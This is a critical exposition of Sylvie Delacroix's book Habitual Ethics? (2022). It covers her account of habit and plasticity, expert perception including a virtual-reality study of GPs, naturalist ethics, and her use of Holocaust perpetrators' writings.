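# Sylvie Delacroix's Habitual Ethics? (2022): habit and moral agency

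## The book and its idea of habit

*Habitual Ethics?* (2022) by Sylvie Delacroix is a short work of moral and legal philosophy about the role of habit in ethical life. Delacroix, a legal philosopher, wrote it supported by a professorial research fellowship at the University of Birmingham. She argues that people need habits to act well, but that the same habits can stop them noticing what matters morally. Whether habits help or hinder depends largely on whether they can still change. She warns that law and data-driven systems can both leave people with habits they can no longer change.

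Hart, an imprint of Bloomsbury, published the book in 2022. The Mozilla Foundation paid for open access, so anyone may download and share it for non-commercial purposes. It has fewer than 150 pages before the index and is divided into two parts. Part I, on the individual, has five chapters, which move from the place of ethics in nature, through skill and professional routine, to how people can criticise what they have grown used to. Part II has one chapter on legal institutions and one on the algorithms that personalise what people see online. In her abstract for the free edition, Delacroix describes the "double edge" of habit, its empowering and its compromising side, and Part I follows this idea fairly closely. The project began during research leave in 2011, when she was asking how moral change happens and, by her own account, kept "thinking in circles".

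Simon Blackburn, a Cambridge philosopher whose work in ethics Delacroix draws on, wrote the foreword. He complains that moral philosophers preoccupied with heroic deeds and intractable dilemmas overlook the "little decencies" that make up most of human conduct. He also thinks the old distrust of habit was partly justified. He believes bad habits come less from personal vice than from surroundings, such as a profession with an ethos of secrecy, an institution where criticism is not tolerated, or the commercial algorithms behind social media.

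### The question mark

Many readers will hear a contradiction in the phrase "habitual ethics". On a common view, ethics begins when someone steps back from what they usually do to ask how to live, so a person who does the right thing out of habit has skipped the ethical part. Delacroix takes this worry seriously. She grants that living well sometimes requires people to question what they usually do, and she does not suppose that good enough habits would remove that need.

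The phrase "habitual ethics" can also seem unremarkable to someone who thinks that moral judgements merely express attitudes, since attitudes become habitual like everything else. Delacroix rejects both this response and the charge of contradiction. She argues that habitual ethics is possible only as long as the question "how should I, or we, live?" remains open, so that its answers can change as surroundings, needs and aspirations change. Once the answers become fixed, she calls the result ideology, however good they were to begin with. Most of the book is about how they become fixed.

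Delacroix also thinks that philosophers have wrongly focused on pure deliberation, which is rare compared with all that people do intelligently without deliberating. In her view, a theory of ethics that covers only pure deliberation leaves out most of moral life.

### How a habit begins

Delacroix defines habit by how it forms. A person repeats a movement, a posture or a way of thinking until the pattern slips out of awareness, if only for a moment. Nobody can date that point with much precision, because the fading of awareness is part of how the habit forms. The person may have set out to acquire the habit, or it may have developed unnoticed in response to a setting.

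Her main example, told in the first person, is a runner. She goes jogging at seven every morning for weeks, but she has no habit yet, because each morning she still has to will herself out of the door and remind herself of her fitness goals. Then one day she steps onto the pavement in her running gear and realises that she is due in five minutes on a video call she was preparing for only the night before. The slip is inconvenient, but she has reason to celebrate it, because her running no longer depends on her thinking about why she runs.

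The example shows that habit is more than regularity, since weeks of disciplined running involved plenty of repetition but did not yet amount to a habit. Once the habit forms, running takes her less effort. She no longer has to summon up the goal or fight the desires that would keep her in bed, and she can think about the news instead. Habit also has a drawback, which the example already shows, since a mistake proves that the habit exists. Delacroix pairs this mistake with a less welcome one, in which she cycles halfway to her son's school before realising that she should be collecting him from the other side of town.

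### Three tests that fail

This definition covers only how a habit begins. Researchers more often look for a distinguishing feature that a habit has for as long as it lasts, and Delacroix thinks none of the usual candidates works.

Experimenters who study animals tend to call a pattern of behaviour a habit if it persists after its goal has disappeared or lost its value, as when an animal goes on working for food it no longer wants. Delacroix acknowledges that this test is appealing because it gives experimenters something to observe in a creature that cannot report its aims, but she argues that it fails for human beings for two reasons. First, a habit can still have a goal. Tying one's shoelaces is a habit, yet people do it to achieve an outcome (she takes the example from Javier Bernacer and Jose Ignacio Murillo). Second, losing sight of a goal does not make an action a habit, as when someone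 goes downstairs to fetch a book and, on arriving, wonders what the trip was for.

Psychologists have not accepted this point. Wendy Wood and Dennis Rünger, whom Delacroix cites, count insensitivity to short-term changes of goal among the defining features of habit, though they allow that people with enough motivation can adapt a habit to the circumstances. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Delacroix herself illustrates habit with the bicycle ride towards the school, which shows the kind of short-term insensitivity Wood and Rünger describe, but she denies that such lapses define habit. A habit that does not adjust to a change of plan one day may still be open to reshaping over a month.

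Lack of awareness also fails as a test of habit. While drafting the book, Delacroix was acutely aware of her writing habits and was trying to correct them, but they were still habits. Her definition allows for this because it requires only that a pattern escaped awareness at some time, even if the person later becomes aware of it again.

Automaticity, the degree to which an action runs without deliberate control, is a harder case. Psychologists often use the word interchangeably with "habit", and Delacroix herself calls automaticity the "glue" that allows habits to come into existence. Her objection is that what a habit needs at its birth it need not keep for the rest of its life. Suppose that someone has the habit of greeting people by looking them in the eye, shaking their hand and asking for a name. In some company this person may stop to consider whether a handshake is appropriate, and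 does not thereby lose the habit. In a pandemic the same person might practise announcing loudly that they are sorry not to shake hands, until in time the old greeting has changed beyond recognition. Deliberation can work on a habit while the habit continues. (The exposition is a little untidy at this point. Having called automaticity the glue, Delacroix keeps it off her list of conditions, for fear that readers will mistake it for a permanent requirement.)

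In chapter two, Delacroix develops this point with a scale drawn from the work of Neil Levy and Tim Bayne. The scale begins with fully deliberate action. In automatic agency, which is further along, the experience of doing something fades or disappears, as it does for a driver on a familiar road, but deliberate control returns immediately when conditions are unexpected. The far end includes sleepwalking, epileptic fugue and trance, in which consciousness breaks down globally. Automaticity excludes deliberation only at that end of the scale, and ordinary habits are far from it.

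### Skills, dispositions and addictions

Delacroix admits that her conditions are loose. Many skills, dispositions and addictions meet them, and so do some social practices. She chooses to study the habitual element in each of these rather than look for a further criterion to separate habit from them.

Skill and habit only partly overlap. Many habits involve no skill. Some people are naturally at ease with strangers, or can go straight down a slope the first time they put on skis, and their skill owes little to habit. Others have to train themselves to greet strangers, working through a mental list of steps such as making eye contact, offering a hand and asking for a name. With practice the steps merge, so that shaking hands prompts them to ask for the name, and eventually they do it all without noticing.

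Delacroix treats "habit" and "acquired disposition" as equivalent because, for her purposes, dispositions differ from habits only in that some dispositions are innate. A habit can turn into an addiction, among other things, when its automaticity degenerates. Which label fits may also depend on the observer's perspective. Messy eating can pass for a habit, a disposition picked up from an unspoken norm, or, in the right company, a valuable skill.

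The philosopher Gilbert Ryle set habits apart from intelligent capacities. He wrote in *The Concept of Mind* that a person acting from blind habit acts "automatically and without having to mind what he is doing". Delacroix questions his grounds for drawing so sharp a line, and she blames the behaviourist attitude behind it for the neglect of habit in mainstream analytic philosophy.

Delacroix describes her understanding of the habitual as "unapologetically wide". But if "habit" covers everything from a nervous tic to a shared social practice, the claim that ethical life depends on habit is easy to grant and does not yet tell anyone much. Such a wide definition is defensible only if she can tell good ways of having a habit from bad ones, and for that she has to rely mostly on the distinction between plastic and rigid habits.

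### Plasticity and rigidification

A habit is plastic when it can adapt to changed circumstances, needs or aims. Rigidification is the loss of that capacity. Delacroix holds that the same kind of repetition can produce either a plastic or a rigid habit. Patterns that stay adaptable are more likely to grow into skills or dispositions, while those that stiffen may end in some form of addiction.

Piano practice shows how habit can both help and hinder. A pianist has to begin deliberately, then make gestures and transitions automatic so that reading the score and placing her fingers no longer take up all her attention. She can then engage with the piece and set herself new artistic aims. But a new aim, such as a different tempo or nuance, requires her to change what she has learned. If she can no longer bring an automatic passage back to awareness, or cannot alter it to suit the new aim, the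 habit begins to hold her back.

Discussing professional work in chapter three, Delacroix observes that people seldom lose the ability to become aware of their habits but much more easily lose the ability to adapt them. A doctor might know that her consultations follow a routine and still be unable to conduct one differently.

Delacroix also distinguishes, with some reluctance, between adapting a habit to new goals and adapting one's understanding of oneself, though she doubts that the two can ever be fully separated. A chess player who overlooks an opponent's manoeuvre learns something about chess, but someone who hurts another person's feelings and cannot see why may have to stop believing that they cope well with others, which is much more unsettling. Ethically important habits have to allow for such changes in self-understanding. Delacroix quotes the philosopher Bence Nanay, who warns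 against "know thyself" because people who are sure what kind of person they are leave themselves less room to change.

More plasticity is not always better. The psychologist and philosopher William James, whom Delacroix quotes in chapter five, described a structure that yields to an influence, but not "all at once". A person who changed with every new experience would have no habits or character. Delacroix raises another objection to her own view in chapter four. People who come to support the extermination of others may have habits of thought that adapt too easily to whatever their society accepts. Plasticity is at best a necessary condition of ethical habit, and something else has to determine which changes are worth making.

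The concept is also hard to apply in advance. Delacroix writes of patterns plastic enough to adapt "successfully", but she gives no measure of success that would distinguish plastic habits from rigid ones before circumstances test them. She instead offers cases and an account of the conditions under which adaptation tends to fail.

### Two traditions

Philosophers have disagreed about habit since antiquity. Delacroix relies for this history on the philosopher Clare Carlisle's *On Habit* (2014), which traces two branches of thought, one hostile to habit and one friendly. The hostile branch goes back at least to Parmenides, who in the fifth century BC told his readers to resist the force of habit and "decide by reason". Kant and his successors also belong to it, because they tie freedom to reflective thought and leave habit among the desires and inclinations that merely cause people to act.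 Delacroix objects that philosophers in this branch take the rigidity of habits for granted. She thinks those in the friendly branch underestimate how often habits need to change. Nietzsche fits neither description. He compared a long-lasting habit to a tyrant, feared that life without habit would be intolerable, and recommended a succession of brief habits.

Aristotle taught that people acquire the virtues of character through habituation. He distinguished these from the intellectual virtues, which include *phronêsis*, or practical wisdom. Delacroix describes practical wisdom as the art of finding the right mean in each particular case, given one's aims and the person one is or wants to be. Habit educates the senses on which practical wisdom relies, and practical wisdom in turn strengthens the virtues of character. Delacroix accepts this account but finds that Aristotle says little about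 what should happen when the acquired traits themselves need to change.

A defender might reply that practical wisdom exists to deal with new situations. It does help people work out what generosity requires in an unfamiliar case, but it less clearly helps them discover that their trained sense of generosity has gone wrong. Delacroix traces this gap to Aristotle's picture of human nature, which pays little attention to how a species and its environment keep shaping each other. She considers it a fact about human nature that carefully cultivated habits can become inadequate, so she thinks it dangerous ever to regard habituation as finished.

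Delacroix takes a more active idea of habit from John Dewey, the American pragmatist. A footnote in her first chapter quotes at length from his *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), where Dewey uses "habit" for activity that is shaped by earlier activity, organises smaller elements of action, and stays ready to show itself even when another activity is dominant. Habit in this sense is closer to a standing readiness than to a fixed routine, and the passage supports Delacroix's decision to treat habits and acquired dispositions as one. Her second chapter opens with another passage from the same book, in which Dewey says that people who walk, read aloud, dress, or get on and off streetcars without thinking about it "know how" by means of their habits.

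Delacroix also borrows Dewey's idea of enquiry, which starts when something disturbs a person. She takes her statement of it from an article on clinical ethics by Kim Garchar, who writes that people must be uncomfortable with, or even pained by, the current state of affairs before they truly inquire. Delacroix wants professionals to keep up this "Deweyan" spirit, and in chapter five she argues that the effort needed to maintain it must become habitual. She takes a definition, an epigraph and an attitude from Dewey, but does not explain his theory at length in the first six chapters.

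Two French philosophers gave the sharpest formulation of the idea that habit both helps and harms, and Delacroix draws on them mostly indirectly. At the start of the nineteenth century, Maine de Biran wrote of a "double law" of habit, which he held to be the general cause of both human progress and human blindness. Delacroix takes this from Carlisle, who finds the tension instructive. Maine de Biran wanted to keep the active side of the mind separate from the passive side, but he repeatedly failed to do so when he tried to account for habit.

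Félix Ravaisson took up the double law in *Of Habit*, which he submitted as his doctoral thesis in the 1830s. Rodier (2011), reviewing the English translation in *Félix Ravaisson, Of Habit*, explains that Ravaisson defined habit as "a disposition relative to change" that arises from the continuity or repetition of that change. A living being that repeatedly undergoes a change is less and less affected by it. When the being brings about the change itself, the movement grows easier until it becomes a tendency that precedes the will. Ravaisson gives the example of a baby being rocked to sleep, who gradually stops noticing the rocking and for that reason comes to need it.

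According to Rodier, Ravaisson thought that a person who repeats a sensation actively and in moderation becomes a connoisseur, able to tell fine gradations apart, whereas a person who seeks it over and over and takes it in passively loses discernment. He also denied that habit is blind mechanism, since a habitual movement keeps the form of the intelligence that first directed it. Delacroix's position is close to this, but from her introduction to the opening of chapter seven, Ravaisson's name appears only in the titles of works by Carlisle and by the philosopher Elizabeth Grosz. Delacroix gets the phrase "obscure intelligence" through Grosz and uses it for the many capable things that people do without deliberating.

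Ravaisson believed that as people repeat good actions, their feelings weaken, the tendency to act well takes over, and they come to enjoy the good they do. He was sure that this tendency points towards the good because he believed God was hidden within the soul. Delacroix has no such assurance, because she is a naturalist in the sense that she allows ethics no source outside human needs, feelings and practices. Fading feeling is therefore a more serious problem for her than it was for him, since a person whose habits have gone wrong may no longer feel anything that would alert them to it. In chapter five, she quotes Carlisle's version of the problem, from an article on Ravaisson, which is that if habit wears feelings away, it becomes hard to see what part emotion can still play in moral life.

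## How habit sharpens and dulls moral perception

Ravaisson saw that repetition can turn one person into a connoisseur and leave another unable to tell things apart. In chapters two and three, Delacroix argues that working life does both, often to the same person. Someone with years in a job notices things a newcomer would miss, but those years can also wear away the emotional reactions that would have made her realize a case needed a fresh look. Delacroix asks how people keep responding to normative significance, which is whatever in a situation calls for a response, such as a child's fear during a parent's medical appointment.

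### What the nurses knew

Delacroix's best example of habit sharpening perception comes from a neonatal intensive care unit. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Delacroix stresses that the nurses gained this ability through gradual habituation, and that nobody had trained them in a set of rules.

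The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the nurses could not at first say how they knew. The researchers took them through particular incidents and drew out the cues they relied on, including some that no nursing or medical publication had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a course to teach the cues to new staff. So instructors can teach at least part of what the nurses had learned by habit, a point Delacroix does not mention.

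Klein had come to admire intuition by studying the commanders of firefighting crews. He had expected them to compare two plans, but they usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if it would not work, and turned to another only if they could not fix the first. Kahneman had learned to distrust intuition in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

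Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

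Delacroix makes this point using the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. People get good feedback in a kind environment and learn the right lessons, while the feedback in a wicked one can mislead them. A neonatal unit is fairly kind, because it is contained and a test soon shows whether the nurse was right. The stock market is much less kind, because so many changing circumstances affect a price that an investor can't be sure which of them mattered.

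She accepts this explanation but thinks it leaves out the learner. Two people can spend the same ten years in the same ward and learn very different amounts. Intelligence may account for such gaps in formal study, but she doubts it explains much when people learn by immersion. She suspects that attitude matters more, since some people keep responding to what is in front of them and others stop. People also change the places they work in. If enough colleagues lose interest in doing better, a newcomer will find less there to respond to.

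The complaint is fair, but Kahneman and Klein wanted to know when to trust an expert, and for that the environment may be the most useful thing to check. Delacroix asks instead how an expert stays good, and in chapter two she has little evidence that separates the effect of the learner's attitude from that of the surroundings.

### Awareness and adaptability

Delacroix proposes that a habit keeps supporting this kind of learning only if the person can bring it back to awareness and adapt it. The pianist's goals range from playing at all to setting the tempo of a single phrase, and a marking on the score or a familiar chord may trigger the smaller ones without any thought. If she decides to slow down at a chord where she usually speeds up, and notices her hands speeding up anyway but cannot stop them, she is aware of the habit but cannot adapt it.

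In a footnote, Delacroix cites the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg, who argued that non-experts sometimes outperform experts when a task changes, because the experts' methods have become too automatic to adapt.

Ethical habits must allow for changes in self-understanding, which even a small event can start. Delacroix takes from the philosopher Robert Reed the idea that most people believe they know how to deal with others, and that an hour with someone from a very different background can upset this belief. Professionals often protect themselves by keeping their working self apart from their private one. She regards this as a coping mechanism with ethical and personal drawbacks.

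### The usual man in the usual place

G. K. Chesterton wrote in *Tremendous Trifles* (1909) that the horrible thing about judges, barristers and policemen is that they have "got used to it", not that they are wicked or stupid. They see only "the usual man in the usual place" instead of the prisoner in the dock. Delacroix opens chapter three with this passage and thinks he was exactly right. Chesterton was defending the jury, whose members have had no time to get used to the court, but Delacroix needs a remedy for people who do the job every day.

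An experienced hairdresser can calm a distressed customer, instruct an apprentice and finish a haircut all at once. If she overlooks something outside that routine, it usually does little harm. Delacroix thinks family doctors, criminal lawyers and teachers are in a different position because of the state in which people come to them. Everyone, including a mountain guide's clients, is vulnerable in the sense of having a body and depending on what others know. But illness, prosecution or the loss of a job can also change overnight how others see a person, so that he becomes "the person who has cancer" or "the person accused of rape".

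To resist this, the person needs some say in what the event will mean for his life, and a professional can make that easier or harder. A doctor who discloses every risk has met her formal duty, but she may also have used the disclosure to protect herself, so that the patient leaves well informed without feeling that anything he said mattered. Prejudice can have the same effect. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than he otherwise would.

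Delacroix argues that technical skill is not enough for a professional, because what counts as helping depends on the person who has come for help. The professional therefore cannot fix her aim in advance. Delacroix compares this to learning tennis in a busy playground, where the player must also work out which ball to hit, avoid running children and perhaps settle their quarrels.

She does not extend the claim to every profession. Corporate lawyers and phlebotomists, who draw blood, seldom meet people in this condition, and she asks no more of them than of other skilled service providers. But occupation is only a rough guide. A hairdresser whose client is losing her hair to chemotherapy encounters this vulnerability, while a GP syringing an ear probably does not.

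### Why aspiration is not enough

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas compares virtue to a practised skill. A good tennis player acts intelligently without stopping to deliberate, and her playing does not become routine as long as she still wants to improve. Annas thinks the same is true of virtue. Delacroix accepts the comparison but thinks that wanting to improve is not enough. A doctor can strive for more accurate diagnoses, or an advocate for a higher success rate, and still fail the person who came for help. In an earlier paper, *Habitual Sophia?* (2018), Delacroix called the missing quality "teleological plasticity", a willingness to question whether one's professional goals are the right ones.

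A defender of Annas could reply that a doctor who aspires only to better diagnostic figures aims too low, and that anyone who truly wanted to be a good doctor would also question her goals. If aspiration includes questioning one's goals, Annas and Delacroix nearly agree. Delacroix would still be right that wanting to improve is not enough to make people notice that they are improving at the wrong thing.

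Delacroix turns to Socrates for what is missing. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi says that no man is wiser than Socrates. This puzzles Socrates, who does not think himself wise, and he concludes that he is wiser than others only in recognising what he does not know. Delacroix calls this humility *sophia* and applies it above all to knowledge of other people. A doctor does not know in advance what an illness means to a particular patient, however much medicine she has learned.

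This kind of humility is unpleasant because it involves changing ingrained habits. Delacroix draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that as an action becomes habitual, the brain stores the bodily sensations that go with it, and that these later steer behaviour in similar settings. Reversing the habit means acting against those sensations. Most research on this discomfort concerns addiction, so it covers how people give up a habit better than how they adjust one worth keeping, which Delacroix regrets.

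A professional who adopts a firm theory of good practice can avoid the discomfort of being surprised by her patients. Yet she cannot rethink her whole practice at each appointment. Delacroix compares her to a sailor repairing a boat at sea, who has to keep part of it afloat while working on the rest.

### Sixty-three doctors and a frightened child

Delacroix helped design an experiment that might have shown trained perception at work. In *A Study of Professional Awareness Using Immersive Virtual Reality*, Pan, Collingwoode-Williams and colleagues (2018) recruited 64 GPs and trainee GPs, and analysed the results of 63 because of a technical fault. They told the doctors that the study was testing whether virtual reality could simulate a consultation. Each doctor sat at a real desk with a laptop, facing screens that showed a life-size patient called Chris coming in with his six-year-old son,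 Tom.

Chris has a narrowed heart valve, and two cardiologists have recommended different operations. While seeking advice, he loses his temper with Tom, who flinches. He shouts at the boy again for interrupting to ask for the toilet. Then Chris leaves to take a phone call, and Tom visibly relaxes. The doctor has one minute alone with Tom. If she asks him how things are at home, he looks down or nods.

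The researchers varied two things, which gave four versions of the scene. The cardiologists' letters were either long and dense or short and set out in bullet points, to change the cognitive load, or how much the doctor had to take in. Chris was either openly aggressive or somewhat milder, while Tom behaved in the same way throughout. Afterwards the doctors typed up their notes. Ten people experienced in child safeguarding scored these from 0 to 100 for how well the doctor had recognised the risk to Tom and planned to deal with it. (Delacroix gives the scale in the book as 1 to 10.)

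The team expected experienced GPs to do better, especially when the signs were subtle. But the correlation between years of experience and score was close to zero (−0.05), and qualified GPs did not differ reliably from trainees. The average score was 37 with the dense letters and 45 with the short ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Doctors who reported more stress tended to write worse notes (a correlation of −0.27), as did more neurotic doctors (−0.41). More extraverted doctors (0.35) and more agreeable ones (0.25) tended to write better notes.

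These results are only weak evidence. Pan and colleagues planned their sample to detect a large effect of the letters or of Chris's behaviour, and they concede that the difference between the letters was probably too subtle for a sample of this size. With 63 doctors, a correlation of −0.05 is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and 0.2, which makes a strong benefit from experience unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. The researchers call the findings on stress and personality "incidental". They tested eight characteristics of the doctors, so one or two of the weaker correlations may be due to chance. The doctors may also have noticed more than they wrote in their notes.

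Delacroix acknowledges that the link with stress and personality was unexpected. She reads it as support for her view that changing a habit is emotionally hard, in this case the habit of concentrating on the medical problem. But nobody measured that habit or how hard it was emotionally to change, and she arrived at the interpretation after seeing the results. Pan and colleagues suggest that people with better social skills may have found Chris less taxing and had more attention left for Tom. They also suggest that experience might not have helped because younger doctors have had more recent training in child protection and because long exposure may dull a doctor's response.

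In chapter five, Delacroix adds that the result need not refute the idea that experience trains perception, because many things can stop an experienced doctor from using what she has learned. That is reasonable, but then a positive result would have supported the idea, while a negative one barely counts against it. Kahneman and Klein's account suggests a simpler explanation. A GP who overlooks a frightened child may never find out, so this part of general practice is a rather poor place to learn from experience.

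The clearest result was that the average score was 54 when the father, Chris, was openly aggressive and 28 when he was milder, although Tom behaved identically in both cases. Trainers commonly tell practitioners to watch the child, because an adult is likely to behave differently in front of a professional, but these doctors seem to have responded largely to the adult. Delacroix does not discuss this result in chapters three or five, but it may be the experiment's best evidence about moral perception, since it suggests how easily a quiet child goes unnoticed.

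Richard Lehman (2023), in a *Book review* for BJGP Life, considered what the book offers doctors. He had been a GP in Oxfordshire for 35 years and a professor for three years at Birmingham, the university that supported Delacroix's work. He found the book "brilliant and penetrating" and said he would worry about any medical educator who did not want it at once. He had never seen the phrase about the "continued adaptability" of habits in writing on medical education, though he thinks all such education assumes it. He warned that most of the book's sentences need reading twice, and he declined to summarize it. His one reservation was that it defines habit a little too broadly "in a biological sense", but he chose not to argue the point.

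The review warmly recommends the book and does not test its arguments, but Lehman's description of GPs' work raises a difficulty for them. He describes GPs who must share decisions with patients at ten-minute intervals, amid constant prompts and unnecessary work, until "attention dissolves". A doctor working like this might overlook Tom however adaptable her habits were. The correlation with stress fits this explanation at least as well as Delacroix's.

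### A normal day in the street

People outside the professions get used to things too. In *Ethical Know-How* (1992), Francisco Varela asks his readers to imagine "a normal day in the street". They hear an accident and go straight to see whether they can help. Later, in the office, they notice that a secretary is embarrassed and change the subject with a joke. Varela wanted to show how much ethical action happens immediately, without reasoning. Delacroix agrees, but she finds the scene too optimistic, partly because the passer-by may now be wearing earphones and not hear the accident.

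In Delacroix's own version, a commuter thinking about a meeting on a freezing day steps around a pair of feet sticking out of a covered passageway and considers the flowery pattern on the blanket beside them. Police stop a tall, bearded man with a dark complexion, who protests that he will be late for a job interview. In the crush, the commuter tries to make room for a small schoolgirl, and someone demands to know how they are related. The commuter apologises and moves on.

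The commuter is not callous. They were troubled by the first stop and search, years ago, and willingly signed up for a local tax to help the homeless. Habit has made it easier to get along a crowded pavement, but it has also removed the discomfort that might have led the commuter to question whom the police stop. The commuter still sees well enough to describe the blanket, but no longer senses that the feet call for any response. In the schoolgirl's case, the commuter used to take pride in looking out for smaller people but is now having second thoughts, because a stranger met a considerate act with suspicion. This is the misleading feedback of a wicked environment, and it suggests that surroundings can spoil a good attitude as well as a good intuition.

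The commuter example is invented, so it cannot show how common such numbness is. Delacroix also accepts that everyone needs some numbness, and that doctors and lawyers who face acute distress every day need more than most. She therefore cannot simply say that the commuter should feel everything afresh each morning.

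## How people can question the habits that formed them

If habit has shaped what the commuter notices and considers normal, it is hard to see where criticism could begin. Delacroix asks what sometimes enables people to oppose and change accepted norms.

Delacroix develops her answer in chapters one, four and five. People can judge human practices only by drawing on human feelings and practices, yet ethics requires them to be able to challenge what everyone around them accepts. Reasoning alone cannot secure that ability, because the reasons people find convincing may come from the habits they need to question. The challenge therefore usually has to start with how people attend to one another, and criticism can then build on that.

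### The carpenter's plank

Someone who believes that moral standards come from God or from pure reason can easily say that people criticise their upbringing by comparing it with those standards. Delacroix gives up this explanation. A naturalist, she writes, has only "socially conditioned emotions, practices and habits of evaluation" to work with. Some philosophers conclude that a naturalist can describe what people approve of but cannot say what they ought to do. J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that people are mistaken when they assume in ordinary moral talk that such values exist. Delacroix replies that philosophers reach this conclusion only by first picturing nature without any human responses.

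Delacroix prefers an example from Simon Blackburn. An apprentice carpenter learns to plane wood flat, through encouragement and correction, and one day leaves a plank wavy. Nothing has gone wrong in the chain of causes, since the training produced a disposition and the disposition produced the plank. But people in the workshop want flat wood, so the plank disappoints them and they reject it. Delacroix thinks people acquire standards of friendship and parenthood in much the same way, by holding one another to expectations that grew out of what they already do together.

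Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, raised a sceptical problem for accounts like this. A disposition shows what the apprentice will do, not what he should do, so if he is disposed to leave planks wavy, it is unclear what makes that a mistake. Delacroix answers with the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg's idea of "primitive appropriateness". Someone who has learned to plane wood or follow a signpost also has a sense that this is the fitting way to go on. The sense is primitive because it does not depend on already grasping a rule. On Ginsborg's view, it is how people come to grasp rules. So the apprentice learns to assess planks while he learns to make them, and can recognise a botched one, including his own.

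This explains how people come to treat something as a mistake. A sceptic could still ask what justifies them in doing so, since a sense of fit is another fact about the learner. The question hardly arises in the workshop, because everyone can see whether the table wobbles.

Another old objection is that moral judgements move people to act, whereas facts alone cannot. Delacroix agrees with Peter Railton that part of growing up is developing a sensibility that makes certain things seem simply "to be done". A severely depressed person may judge that he ought to help but feel no motivation to do so. Railton treats such cases as exceptions to the link between judgement and motivation. Delacroix thinks they show that the link depends on emotional responsiveness, which rigid habits may also damage.

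### When the accepted way stops fitting

A carpenter may criticise a colleague's method, then change his mind when her planks come out better than his. Delacroix asks what could prompt a similar change of mind in ethics, and she turns to an episode in her own family. Months before her grandmother died, and after years of cancer treatment, doctors fitted her grandmother with a feeding tube. Delacroix was alarmed that her grandmother had no say, but managed only to ask "Why? Are you sure?", and the doctors told her not to worry. She later joined those who want earlier and more open conversations about what patients hope for at the end of life.

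Such conversations have become more common, she says, because doctors and the public grew uneasy about how brutal relentless treatment can be. She doubts that anyone discovered a mistake in the way the carpenter did. She takes from Bernard Williams the idea that people inhabit their values like a dwelling they never consciously built. As medicine becomes able to prolong life further, the dwelling starts to feel cramped. People can feel this "primitive inappropriateness", as she calls it, before they can say what is wrong.

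The example makes it plausible that unease comes before argument. It helps less in deciding whether the unease is justified, because another relative might have been just as alarmed if the doctors had withheld the tube. Delacroix asks whether these debates merely set one attitude against another or aim at something true about human beings. She points to facts such as people's awareness that they will die. Such facts no doubt explain why feeding tubes matter so much to families, but both relatives could appeal to them.

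In his foreword, Blackburn defends the general approach by comparing it with ordinary knowledge. People can't check all their beliefs about the world at once, but they can rely on some while testing others. The comparison holds as long as enough of a society's moral outlook is sound to rely on, but it is harder to apply to societies where much of that outlook has gone wrong.

### Why so many turned to Kant

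Nazi Germany is the most important case in chapter four. Delacroix cites an estimate that between 100,000 and 500,000 people took a direct part in planning and carrying out the regime's crimes, and most of them were psychologically normal. If being good means fitting in with one's society, it is hard to say what these people did wrong. She argues that ethical agency has to include the capacity to challenge accepted norms.

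After the Second World War, many philosophers looked to reason for the capacity to question one's habits. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who proposed a series of stages of moral development, objected that anyone who equates morality with conformity must accept that "a loyal Nazi was behaving morally". He thought morally mature people judge by principles they have chosen for themselves, although studies found that very few people reach his highest stages. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas once said that the hardest part of his theory to defend was a modified version of Kant's claim to universality, and that he thought he had to defend it because of the Holocaust.

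Delacroix argues against John McDowell, who is a naturalist like her. He holds that upbringing gives people a second nature that makes them sensitive to reasons, so they can step back from an impulse and scrutinise it. He wants even unreflective action to count as a response to reasons, because otherwise it would seem to be a mere effect of causes. Delacroix worries less about causes than about unchecked social influence. If people learn from their culture what counts as a reason, they may respond faithfully to those reasons and still miss what a situation calls for.

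Delacroix thinks abstraction makes habits harder to question, because people who ignore the particulars of a case can carry a shared blind spot from one case to the next. Many theorists nonetheless insist that people should rely only on impersonal reasons, in response to psychologists' reports that a dirty desk or a bad smell can sway moral judgement.

The philosopher Bill Pollard proposes that a habitual action is rational if it coheres with the agent's view of the world, meaning her beliefs, interests, projects and preferences. Biting one's nails against one's better judgement fails this test. Delacroix objects that much worse habits may pass it, because people who repeat an abhorrent practice often enough can adjust their view of the world to suit it.

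McDowell's defenders could say that responding to reasons means responding to good reasons, which a person moved by ideology fails to do. Delacroix partly concedes this when she writes that staying responsive to reasons sometimes requires breaking with existing reasons. Her stronger objection is that McDowell and Pollard both rely on a capacity to step back from habit without explaining what prompts people to use it.

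### Letters and diaries from the killing

To show reasoning at its worst, Delacroix relies on *Distortions of Normativity* by the philosophers Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010), which examines what three lower-level perpetrators of the Holocaust wrote at the time. She quotes two of the perpetrators.

Kretschmer, a pharmacist, served in a unit that took part in mass executions. He wrote home that he was in a gloomy mood and that the sight of the dead, women and children among them, was not cheering. But he added that the war would decide whether the German people survived. He called his distress a weakness, and thought the best way to overcome it was "to do it more often. Then it becomes a habit." Delacroix says in her conclusion that this passage triggered much of the research behind the book.

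Johann Paul Kremer, a 58-year-old anatomist with a doctorate in philosophy, spent three months at Auschwitz. He described an operation in the women's camp as "the most horrible of all horrors". He also picked out emaciated prisoners who interested him and questioned them on the dissecting table just before their deaths. In Delacroix's reading, both men used principle to quiet an intense emotional reaction.

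The pattern is clear in Kretschmer, who states the principle, although the SS had rejected him for doing badly on an ideology course. It is less clear in Kremer, because the passages Delacroix quotes from him show horror and professional detachment but no argument that leads from one to the other. His account of the dissecting table also reads more like one of his postwar statements to interrogators than a diary entry, so he may have adopted its cold tone only later.

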